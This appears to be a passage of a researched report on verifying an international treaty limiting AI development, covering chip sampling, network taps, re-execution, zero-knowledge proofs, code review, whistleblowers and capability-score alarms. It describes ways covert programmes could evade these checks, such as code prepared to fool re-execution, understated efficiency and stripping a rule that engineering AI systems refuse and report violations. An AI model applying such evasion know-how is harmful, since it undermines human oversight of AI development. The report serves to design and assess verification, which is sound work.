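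| Efficiency gain | Chips in the forbidden run | Share of the facility | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,500 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 1,450 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

With a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a sample of 300 chips would include an offending chip only 26 per cent of the time. To keep the same chance of finding one, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the gain, though 3,000 chips would still be only 2 per cent of those in this facility. The calculation assumes that every offending chip recorded a hash while the forbidden weights were in its memory.

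The protocol does make some assumptions about the design. It records weights, which an AI system made of ordinary code doesn't have. Firmware could fingerprint everything in memory instead, but ordinary programs constantly change much of their memory, so the owner would have far more to explain. Analog chips that store weights as conductances are also difficult to fingerprint, because each reading gives a slightly different result and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash.

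Re-running parts of a transcript may also fail to catch code and data prepared specifically to deceive this kind of check. Baker and colleagues list detecting them as one of the problems still to solve. Shavit's protocol remains a proposal, and it needs firmware that both the owner and the inspectors can trust.

### Network taps and re-execution

Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip, so some newer proposals move the record-keeping outside it. Cankaya's draft describes a complete system of network taps and re-execution, while Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford, work out a design for the tap. In the draft, a single declared request to a language model goes through these steps:

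1. The request enters the monitored computers by cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes go to the inspectors. A fibre splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can confirm that nothing except hashes has left the building.
3. The owner stores the original data and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic was.
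4. At some later time, the inspectors select hashes at random. The owner must load the matching data into a set of isolated computers inside its own facility.
5. Computers belonging to each side check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded answer.
6. The computers screen the job for compliance, for example by checking that it used an approved model. They release a short verdict only if both sides' machines agree.

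An owner who can't supply data that match a hash fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so Cankaya would have the parties investigate.

Re-execution works for any kind of program, including a transformer, an evolution strategy or a set of handwritten rules, because it tests only whether the code produces a given output from a given input. To pass, the owner must supply the real program, so the software on the isolated computers can examine even an unfamiliar design in full, as long as that design produced some of the recorded traffic. Only the final step, screening for compliance, requires a judgement about the design.

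Some unfamiliar methods might be fairly easy to check. For example, Sarkar and colleagues' evolution strategy scores about a million copies of a model for each update, but inspectors would not have to re-run them all. If 1 per cent of the scores were false, re-running 300 randomly chosen copies would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false score, by the same formula as for sampled chips.

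Training is harder to follow than a single request. A tap at the boundary can record the training data going in and the finished model coming out, but not the huge volume of messages that chips exchange during training. Cankaya leaves those internal links untapped by default because they are expensive to monitor. Inspectors would need saved copies of the partly trained model, as in Shavit's protocol, to re-run selected stretches of training. They would also need about 145 H100s to re-run a thousandth of the example run in the same 100 days.

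The Oxford design has a narrower aim than the complete system. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving a data centre, and does not directly detect the work inside. Cankaya, Kryś and their co-authors also assume that the traffic consists mostly of customers' requests to language models, and they leave the re-execution to other researchers. They have tested the tap only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Existing equipment performs similar tasks at that speed, and they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

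### What re-execution requires of the hardware

Re-running an ordinary AI computation often doesn't match the record exactly, because computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When thousands of chips add up numbers in whatever order they finish, the last digits vary from run to run.

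Developers can fix the order, but this slows the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent. The slowdown would be much greater for some ways of splitting a larger model across chips, because the repeatable settings for one common type of exchange between chips currently reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. For inference, Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that results are already exactly repeatable on the same hardware with the same software and the same grouping of requests, so the owner would have to record these details.

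These solutions are for digital chips and don't remove the noise in analog or thermodynamic ones, so re-execution works better on conventional hardware, whatever software it runs. Inspectors could accept any answer within an agreed margin, but the wider the margin, the less a match would prove. They might also need a supply of the same unusual chips, or an accurate enough digital simulation of them.

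### Accounting for all computing capacity

Re-execution can show that a declared job was real without showing that it kept all the chips busy. To rule out an undeclared job, inspectors have to compare the computing the owner declared with the computing the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few to carry out a violation.

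For a single declared job, the number of unexplained chips is:

unexplained = N − C / (r × u × T)

N is the number of chips at the site, C is the number of operations in the job, r is a chip's peak speed, T is the length of the period, and u is the average fraction of peak speed at which the job should run. Inspectors can count the chips, and re-execution helps them establish C, but u is difficult to determine.

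Suppose the owner of a site with 10,000 H100s declares one job of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the job needs all 10,000 chips. If the program could run at 50 per cent, it would need only 8,000. The other 2,000 could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in the same period, seven times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold. An error of ten percentage points in the estimated speed is therefore enough to conceal a serious violation.

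Inspectors can estimate u fairly well for a conventional transformer because many developers have published figures for similar jobs. They have no such figures for an unfamiliar design. An owner might declare that its new method runs at 15 per cent of peak speed, and this could be honest, since AI chips suit some kinds of arithmetic much better than others. Baker and colleagues consider this an open problem and say researchers need a way to estimate, from a workload and a description of the machines, how efficiently the workload should run and what physical signature, such as power use, it should have.

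Inspectors could partly replace predictions of a job's speed and power use with measurements, taken while they re-run a sample of the job on the same type of chip. A small test may miss the delays from thousands of chips waiting for one another, so the full job could still run more slowly for innocent reasons. The test also doesn't show whether the owner could have written a faster program. An agreement could make the owner bear that uncertainty, for example by requiring it to run unusually inefficient jobs on fewer chips and switch the rest off. This would be safe for the verifier but would penalise anyone with a promising new method not yet optimised.

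### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires the owner to load its secrets into machines that partly belong to a rival. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data, would avoid this. The owner could prove, for example, that a training run followed the declared procedure and stayed below a compute threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a version for large training runs. Before training, the owner publishes a hash that commits it to an architecture, dataset and set of starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while taps record messages between groups of chips. The auditor picks random steps, and the owner has to prove that the declared procedure produced the recorded values. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 of the numbers at random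 would have less than a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error.

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that checking only selected steps would bring the added cost on the training side below 10 per cent, and that a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months. These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Researchers have used existing methods to prove the output of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and single steps of limited further training at that size, though with simplified arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre's team describes proving backpropagation at a realistic scale as the riskiest part of its plan.

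At present the approach depends heavily on the model's design. The proposal provides proofs for eight kinds of operation, chosen to cover one training step of a transformer. An architecture with other operations would need new proofs. The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3.

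It would also hide the model's architecture, which an auditor looking for new designs would want to see. The auditor would see only the architecture's number of layers and approximate size. A proof could show that an unfamiliar model stayed below 10^24 FLOP, but it would not show that the model was unfamiliar unless the parties also agreed to prove something about novelty.

### Allowlists and reviews for novel methods

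If a rule forbids listed kinds of work, inspectors have to recognise each kind, and they miss any they don't recognise. Under an allowlist, they look for approved work and refer everything else for review. They can therefore stop an unconventional design and ask questions about it without understanding it or even knowing that it is AI.

An allowlist works only if inspectors can reliably match a job to the list. If they rely on a classifier based on power use, an unfamiliar job whose power use looks ordinary will pass as approved work. If they rely on the owner's label, they need re-execution to show that the approved program is the one that ran. An allowlist combined with re-execution is therefore much stronger against new designs than one based on outward signs.

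Scher considers allowlists both for running models and for training them. He favours allowing only approved models to run, because it is so hard to rule out that a given model could do forbidden research. Chips would then need a way to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent he finds is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which has a poor record.

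His proposal for training, published in June 2026, is to review code for novel methods. Owners of monitored clusters would submit the code for every training run, or for every run above a threshold. Reviewers would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A covert programme could develop a new method on hidden chips, but it couldn't scale up that method in the largest data centres without exposing it. The review wouldn't detect a programme that has enough hidden chips for the final run as well.

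If the list were strict, inspectors would approve exact programs and compare their hashes, so correcting a single typo would send a program back for review. If it were looser, they would approve families of methods, such as transformers trained by backpropagation, and someone would have to decide whether a change falls within the family. Moonshot AI's changes to 24 layers of K3.1 Pro would be a difficult case. The list would have to describe how a program's parts fit together, because new methods often rearrange familiar operations.

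### What would reviews cost legitimate research?

Most people who try new methods have nothing to hide, so nearly every referral would be a false alarm. If 5 per cent of 10,000 training jobs contained something not on the list, reviewers would have 500 cases to examine and might find no violation in any of them. They could read the code, so they would at least have better evidence than a classifier's operators do. But a researcher might wait weeks to try an idea that turned out not to work. Scientists in other fields, who often write their own programs for AI chips, could face the same delay unless the rules exempted them.

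Scher suggests that high-risk organisations, such as leading AI companies, could register their research plans in advance and have software screen most of them. He acknowledges that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. He also warns that clumsy restrictions could damage research they were not meant to cover, and that governments could misuse the wider set of mechanisms for political repression or excessive surveillance.

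Secrecy may be an even bigger obstacle. New training methods are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and an international review would bring many companies' methods together in one place. Scher proposes having an AI system read the code and release only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a program contains a novel training algorithm. A rival who learned of that finding would still know there was something worth stealing. Inspectors would also need to know that the right review took place every time, that the reviewing system was competent, and that nobody had manipulated it.

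A less intrusive arrangement would let inspectors review code only when another check gave them a reason to, such as an unknown reading or a job with an implausibly low declared efficiency. Most researchers would avoid review, but inspectors would miss a new method that looked ordinary from outside. Governments that mainly fear a conventional violation might accept this, but those that fear a breakthrough in efficiency have more reason to insist on reading all the code, at least for the largest runs.

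### How the checks compare

| Check | Does it depend on knowing the design? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Yes. It learns from known examples, and needs an "unknown" answer for anything else | Tested on up to eight chips at a time, but not on unfamiliar learning methods |
| Limits on connections between chips | Yes. They assume that training needs much more communication than inference | Proposed |
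| Saved weight records and sampled chips | Slightly. There must be weights that a chip can record digitally | Proposed |
| Network taps | No, for digital traffic | Proposed in detail; prototyped as a software simulation |
| Re-execution | No, for software; the hardware must give repeatable results | Repeatability tested at small scale; complete system proposed |
| Accounting for all capacity | Partly. Inspectors need to know how efficiently the job should run | Proposed |
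| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, in their current form | Prototyped for inference and limited further training; proposed for large training runs |
| Allowlist with re-execution | No. Inspectors refer anything that is not on the list | Proposed |
| Review for novel methods | No, but reviewers must know which methods already exist | Proposed |

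## Can people, money and documents reveal a hidden programme?

All the checks on computers start with a data centre that inspectors already know about. A hidden programme also has staff, bills and paperwork, which can reveal it however its AI works. For example, an engineer can report a secret project whether it trains transformers or simulates a brain.

Scher groups his 28 mechanisms by target and ranks each group by informally estimated costs and benefits. Among the eight for covert projects, whistleblowers rank first, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering, for known and unknown targets. He writes that whistleblowing and intelligence gathering are well established and would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Whistleblower programmes also intrude very little on people who have nothing to report. By contrast, reviews of code and chip use work only on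 organisations and chips that inspectors have already found. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has tested any of these methods on a hidden AI programme.

### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors in the paper describing GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as suppliers and the people who build and maintain the data centres.

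Common tools for secure communication, such as the Tor network, do not protect someone whose computer is bugged or whose employer is filming them. Baker and colleagues therefore want employers to regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the visit doesn't reveal who talked. The verifier asks questions both sides have agreed on, and staff can look at the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work, because even someone who has never heard of a secret project might notice that a declaration is wrong.

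This arrangement suits declared companies. A state would not send the staff of a project it denies having, so those staff would need an anonymous way to report it and somewhere safe to go. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

He also suggests rewards, modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project might never pay a fine, so the parties to a treaty would have to fund the reward. Rewards can also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations.

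Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives. Money was a factor in 27 per cent of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Six of the cases came from the intelligence world, so strict secrecy does not always prevent disclosure.

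At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years. A covert programme could finish many 100-day training runs in that time. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample contains only successful and mostly famous whistleblowers, so we can't use it to estimate how often people who know a secret stay silent.

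### How likely is a leak?

A simple model shows why the size of a project matters. Suppose that each of N insiders has the same small chance p of disclosing the secret in any year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one disclosure within t years is approximately:

P = 1 − exp(−p × N × t)

If p, the chance that any one insider exposes the project in a given year, is 1 in 10,000, a project with 1,000 insiders has a 39 per cent chance of exposure within five years. With 50 insiders, the chance is 2.5 per cent, and it would take almost 140 years to reach 50 per cent.

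Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to ask whether a faked moon landing, for example, could have stayed secret. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 insiders, lasted about six years.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, had up to 6,700 insiders and lasted 25 years after the treatment became available.
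- The Federal Bureau of Investigation's use of unsound forensic methods, with about 500 insiders, continued for six years after a scientist there began to complain.

Grimes solved for p by assuming that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The results range from 4.09 in a million for PRISM to 2.45 in 10,000 for the forensic scandal, a 60-fold difference. The table applies these values to a five-year project, using the number of people credited on GPT-4 as the middle case.

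| Yearly chance of disclosure per person | 50 insiders | 287 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 13% | 39% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (Grimes's highest) | 6% | 30% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 76% | 99% |

The estimates depend heavily on who counts as an insider. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, such as the National Security Agency's entire staff, to keep p low. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysis specialists had known about the bad methods, the same calculation would give a p of about 1 in 230.

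Critics have attacked both the equations and the data. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for secrets whose number of insiders changes over time, but his results for a constant number of insiders did not change. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values he put into the model "completely unsupportable".

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen's more basic objection, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), is that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so exposed cases can't show how often secrets fail. Using only exposed cases makes Grimes's estimate of p too high, while his generous counts of insiders make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Hagen adds that many plots need secrecy only until they achieve their aim, and that a genuine confession may never get beyond rumour. A verifier would therefore have to receive a tip in time and be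 able to confirm it.

For AI, p is unknown because no hidden programmes are known from which to estimate it, and it probably differs between countries. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) models a leak as a contest of power, in which the leaker weighs the chance of protection and the journalist must be able to resist pressure from the people exposed. All three of Grimes's secrets came out in the United States, so they are a poor guide to leaks in a state that can threaten a whistleblower's family. But Scher and colleagues expect that some people in a secret project would fear superintelligence, which would give them an unusually strong reason to talk.

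Insiders' decisions to talk are not independent, because they work under the same security rules and a project can select all of them for loyalty. If each insider independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project each year, a 1,000-person project would have a 39 per cent chance of being exposed within five years. Suppose instead that nobody ever talks in half of all projects, and that each insider's yearly chance is 2 in 10,000 in the other half. The average chance per insider is still 1 in 10,000, but the average chance of exposure within five years falls to 32 per cent.

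### Interviews, intelligence and searches

Interviews don't depend on anyone volunteering. Inspectors question researchers and officials separately and look for contradictions between their accounts.

The formula for sampling chips also applies to interviews. If each insider has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the project in an interview, interviewing all 50 members of a small project would expose it 92 per cent of the time, compared with only 23 per cent for interviewing five. Nobody has measured this chance for AI researchers, but the example shows that interviews could work well against a small team if inspectors knew whom to question. Scher and Thiergart think states could organise interviews within a year, in neutral places and with guarantees of safety. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

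Intelligence agencies can help find the people to question. If they already have a target, such as a leading AI company, they can intercept communications, recruit sources and look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring. Otherwise, they first have to work out who might be running a project. Scher compares this with past searches for secret weapons programmes but expects AI research to be harder to detect, because its only notable physical signs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips.

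Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools such as satellites. They also prohibited interference with the other side's tools. An AI treaty could copy both rules, though satellites are less useful for detecting a small laboratory than a missile silo.

Intelligence can be hard to share because evidence may reveal its source. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. The draft treaty would set up a division to combine information from all parties, who would have to trust it with their secrets.

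Once there is a suspect, inspectors can search buildings, computers and files. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so even an unfamiliar method is likely to leave notes and code. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host can't refuse. No state has used this right, so its existence doesn't guarantee that governments will search a rival's laboratory on suspicion alone.

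Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters or chip buyers to catch people willing to join a covert project. These could deter private researchers and chip owners, but a state project that recruits from its own institutes may never approach anyone outside them.

### Following the money

An organisation running a hidden programme still has to pay for chips, electricity and salaries. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing an organisation's accounts to see whether its cash flows add up, and checking whether its stated work makes sense. Their example of a doubtful claim is a major AI company saying it used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. An organisation can forge its accounts, but this is riskier if its accountants can report the fraud safely.

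Financial evidence becomes weaker as efficiency improves. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need chips worth about $4.5 billion to finish in 100 days. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the chips would cost about $45 million, and with a thousandfold gain about $4.5 million. A private group might struggle to explain even the smallest of these sums, but for a government or a large university it could be an ordinary equipment purchase. An unusual pattern of spending might then be more revealing than the amount. For example, it would be worth asking why a brain research institute had suddenly hired chip designers.

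### What changes with an unconventional programme?

A conventional covert programme would have to recruit from the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI, so agencies could notice if some of the best-known of them disappeared from view.

An unconventional programme might recruit neuroscientists for a brain-inspired project, or physicists for one based on optical chips. Many of them would not be on a list drawn up from the staff of AI companies. A list of everyone with possibly relevant skills would be far too long, since Scher and colleagues' broadest estimate, which includes all software engineers, is tens of millions of people. It would be better to identify a few unusual routes to advanced AI and watch the leading specialists in each. In a field with only a few hundred experts, colleagues would soon notice if 20 people took jobs they couldn't discuss.

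How a programme departs from known designs also affects how many people know about it. A new algorithm can start with a handful of researchers, who could keep it secret for decades according to the leak model. New hardware involves far more people. One manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A programme that avoids Nvidia's supply chain by designing its own chip would therefore probably have more potential witnesses.

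If AI systems can do research, fewer people will know about a hidden programme and be able to reveal it. Scher expects AI to take over much of this research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. If each insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50 would reduce the chance of a leak within five years from 39 to 2.5 per cent.

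Some people would still be involved, including the project's leaders and those who maintain its data centre. Baker and colleagues mention a possible rule requiring AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A covert programme could remove this behaviour, but someone would have to do it or order it, and that person could talk. Scher adds that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people, but inspectors can monitor only systems on computers they can reach.

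### Watching what scientists publish

The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. The most relevant attempt comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues tried to track Chinese work towards general AI, meaning broadly capable AI that can cope with new situations. They monitored three routes: ordinary machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces, which connect brains directly to machines.

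Researchers profiled about 30 institutions and built a prototype "watchboard". Analysts draw up a list of 100 to 200 search terms in Chinese and English, including the names of scientists. Software searches for these terms in a database of people and institutions, collections of academic papers, news and websites. Analysts review the matches and adjust the list as they learn more. Choosing the terms is the hard part, because nobody agrees on what progress towards general AI would look like.

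In 2021 Hannas and colleagues looked again at Xiamen University, whose "artificial brain" project had ended ten years earlier. A 2017 survey of general AI programmes had dropped the university from its list. They found a new AI institute, continuing publications on general AI and 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent. They concluded that the university was returning to the subject and may never have left it.

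The researchers missed a much larger development in Wuhan. One school at Wuhan University had published 1,249 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, the second-highest total in the country. Another Wuhan university had received a $10.2 million grant for mapping whole brains. That was more than the combined value of all 69 AI and brain research grants they had counted for 2018, so they left it out of their totals as an outlier. They also missed the AI computing centre that the city opened in May 2021.

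Neither city was hiding anything, so the two cases show how easily analysts can overlook public information, but they are weak evidence of how well analysts would detect a secret project. The system that finally drew attention to Wuhan was also fairly conventional. It was inspired by OpenAI's GPT-3 and combined text, images and sound. A list of unusual research routes would be little help in finding a project like that, but counting papers and grants by city might have revealed it earlier. Hannas and colleagues say they may have overlooked a major advance "in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

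A lack of publications can sometimes reveal a secret programme. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a library for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and saw that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, but Flerov based his conclusion on what was missing from the journals.

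A stop in publishing would be harder to interpret in AI, because companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and law-abiding scientists would also stop publishing under a ban on frontier research. A gap in one researcher's output is weak evidence. Someone who averages four papers a year has about a 2 per cent chance of publishing none in a given year, so about 180 of 10,000 such researchers would publish nothing that year by chance. It would be much more suspicious if most of the experts in one small, legal field stopped publishing at the same time. Analysts could notice this without understanding the new method, provided they were already following the field.

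### Can rivals observe each other's progress?

Some strategists would rely on this kind of observation even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project, and the fear of sabotage discourages states from trying.

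In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms and architectures may matter just as much. A breakthrough could come faster than agencies can detect and interpret it. The work is spread over many laboratories. Finally, spying can cause a crisis, especially when a rival can't tell whether the spies want to monitor its progress or steal it.

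Arnold fears that the United States might miss a powerful new Chinese architecture, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had achieved so much with comparatively little money and hardware.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that states must learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They expect cyber espionage to be relatively easy, and hope that AI will help with verification once dangerous projects need less computing power. Arnold answers that a deterrent shouldn't rely on tools that don't exist yet.

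The DeepSeek example is weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek was a known company that released its models openly, so officials' surprise came from paying it too little attention. Its training also exceeded the draft treaty's Strict Threshold, so inspectors under the treaty would have been looking for a project of that size.

A treaty would also answer some of Arnold's other concerns. It could give inspectors access to staff and sites, and make some forms of spying acceptable to both sides. A false alarm would lead first to questions or an inspection, whereas under mutual sabotage it could lead to an attack. But his point about new architectures still holds for a small team that needs little computing, because inspectors with the right to question the team would still have to discover that it exists. Scher is uncertain how easy it will be to verify limits on research, and sees reasons for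 both optimism and pessimism.

### The danger of repression

Monitoring people can do more harm than monitoring chips, so Scher's warning about political repression matters most here. His catalogue includes secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their phones and monitoring software on their work devices. Unconventional designs increase the danger because they give governments a reason to extend this surveillance to neuroscientists, physicists and anyone else who might find a new route to advanced AI.

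Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would sponsor the work, and thinks that even an unreliable result could be a useful reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because of the potential for abuse. Screening would also produce many false accusations. If 10 of 10,000 researchers belonged to a covert project, a test that detects 80 per cent of lies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers would flag eight members of the project and about 500 innocent people.

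To limit the harm, inspectors could keep to questions agreed in advance, and a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But this oversight doesn't protect researchers from their own government. If that government is running the covert programme, having its representative in the room gives them a reason to stay silent. Private meetings with the verifier are safer for whistleblowers, but they require the government to let foreign inspectors speak to its scientists alone.

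## Can capability be measured directly, whatever the design?

To test what a system can do, inspectors need only some questions, a way to put them to the system and a way to mark the answers. A correct solution to a chemistry problem earns the same mark whether it comes from a transformer, a diffusion model or a set of handwritten rules. Inspectors therefore seem not to need to know in advance how the AI works.

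Scher includes such tests among his 28 mechanisms, as a way to detect unexplained gains in capability. If an agreement has capped computing and restricted research, AI systems should more or less stop improving. A clear improvement then suggests that someone has used more computing than they declared or has found a better method. Scher thinks the tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development itself, for example because governments would not accept closer monitoring.

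### How to build one score from many tests

Epoch AI publishes a general score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The index assumes that each system has a single level of ability, A, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected result is:

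expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (A − D)))

A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. A steep benchmark separates systems of similar ability better, but only near its own difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Epoch AI expects a system with an ECI of 140 to get 25 per cent and one with an ECI of 150 to get 72 per cent. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but less steep, it expects the same systems to get 39 and 59 per cent.

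Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the published results. Two systems can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from other systems link those tests. The calculation uses no information about a system's size, computing or design, so it could in principle include a system with an unconventional design. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

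A single capability score doesn't show how a model's ability varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, while several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

### How would an alarm for unexplained gains work?

Inspectors would predict a system's score from its declared inputs, then investigate if the real score was much higher. The slope that Ho and colleagues measured in Meta's Llama models works out at about 9.2 ECI points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Their estimate of what better methods add, with computation held constant, works out at about 7 points a year. This gives a simple formula:

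predicted score = S₀ + 9.2 × log₁₀(C / C₀) + 7 × t

S₀ and C₀ are the score and training computation of a known reference model, C is the new model's declared computation, and t is the number of years between the two releases.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, is the reference here. Epoch AI lists it at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and gives it a score of 127.8. DeepSeek-R1 came out six months later and used 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Starting from Llama's score, the smaller amount of computation lowers R1's predicted score by 9 points and six months of progress raise it by 3.5, which gives 122.3. R1 actually scored 139.3, 17 points higher. A developer would need about 70 times as much computation to gain those 17 points through computation alone.

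| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 122.3 | 139.3 | +17.0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 115.9 | 130.8 | +14.9 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 140.8 | 138.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 141.1 | 137.2 | −3.9 |

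An alarm set at 10 points would flag R1 and Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released openly, but not two models that took roughly 90 times as much computation as R1.

The result depends heavily on the reference model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, scored 129.3 with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using it as the reference shrinks R1's excess to about 10 points, which corresponds to 13 times the computation instead of 70. Inspectors would do better to fit the prediction to many models at once.

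### How large is the prediction error?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar prediction to 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, excluding reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They used each model's training computation, release period and developer to predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Together, the three factors explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores.

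Large errors remain after allowing for all three factors. Among the major developers' models, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would still have needed 41 times as much computation as those at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread. If inspectors are willing to investigate 1 per cent of honest models, they have to set the alarm at an apparent gain of about 29-fold. A real tenfold gain would then set it off only 23 per cent of the time, a hundredfold gain 80 per cent, and a thousandfold gain 99 per cent. The errors could be larger for a new developer, which has no earlier models from which to estimate its usual efficiency.

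The alarm is therefore too crude to detect ordinary cheating, such as a developer using three times the computing it declared. It would work best at detecting a huge gain in efficiency, which also makes a programme hard to find by its chips or power use.

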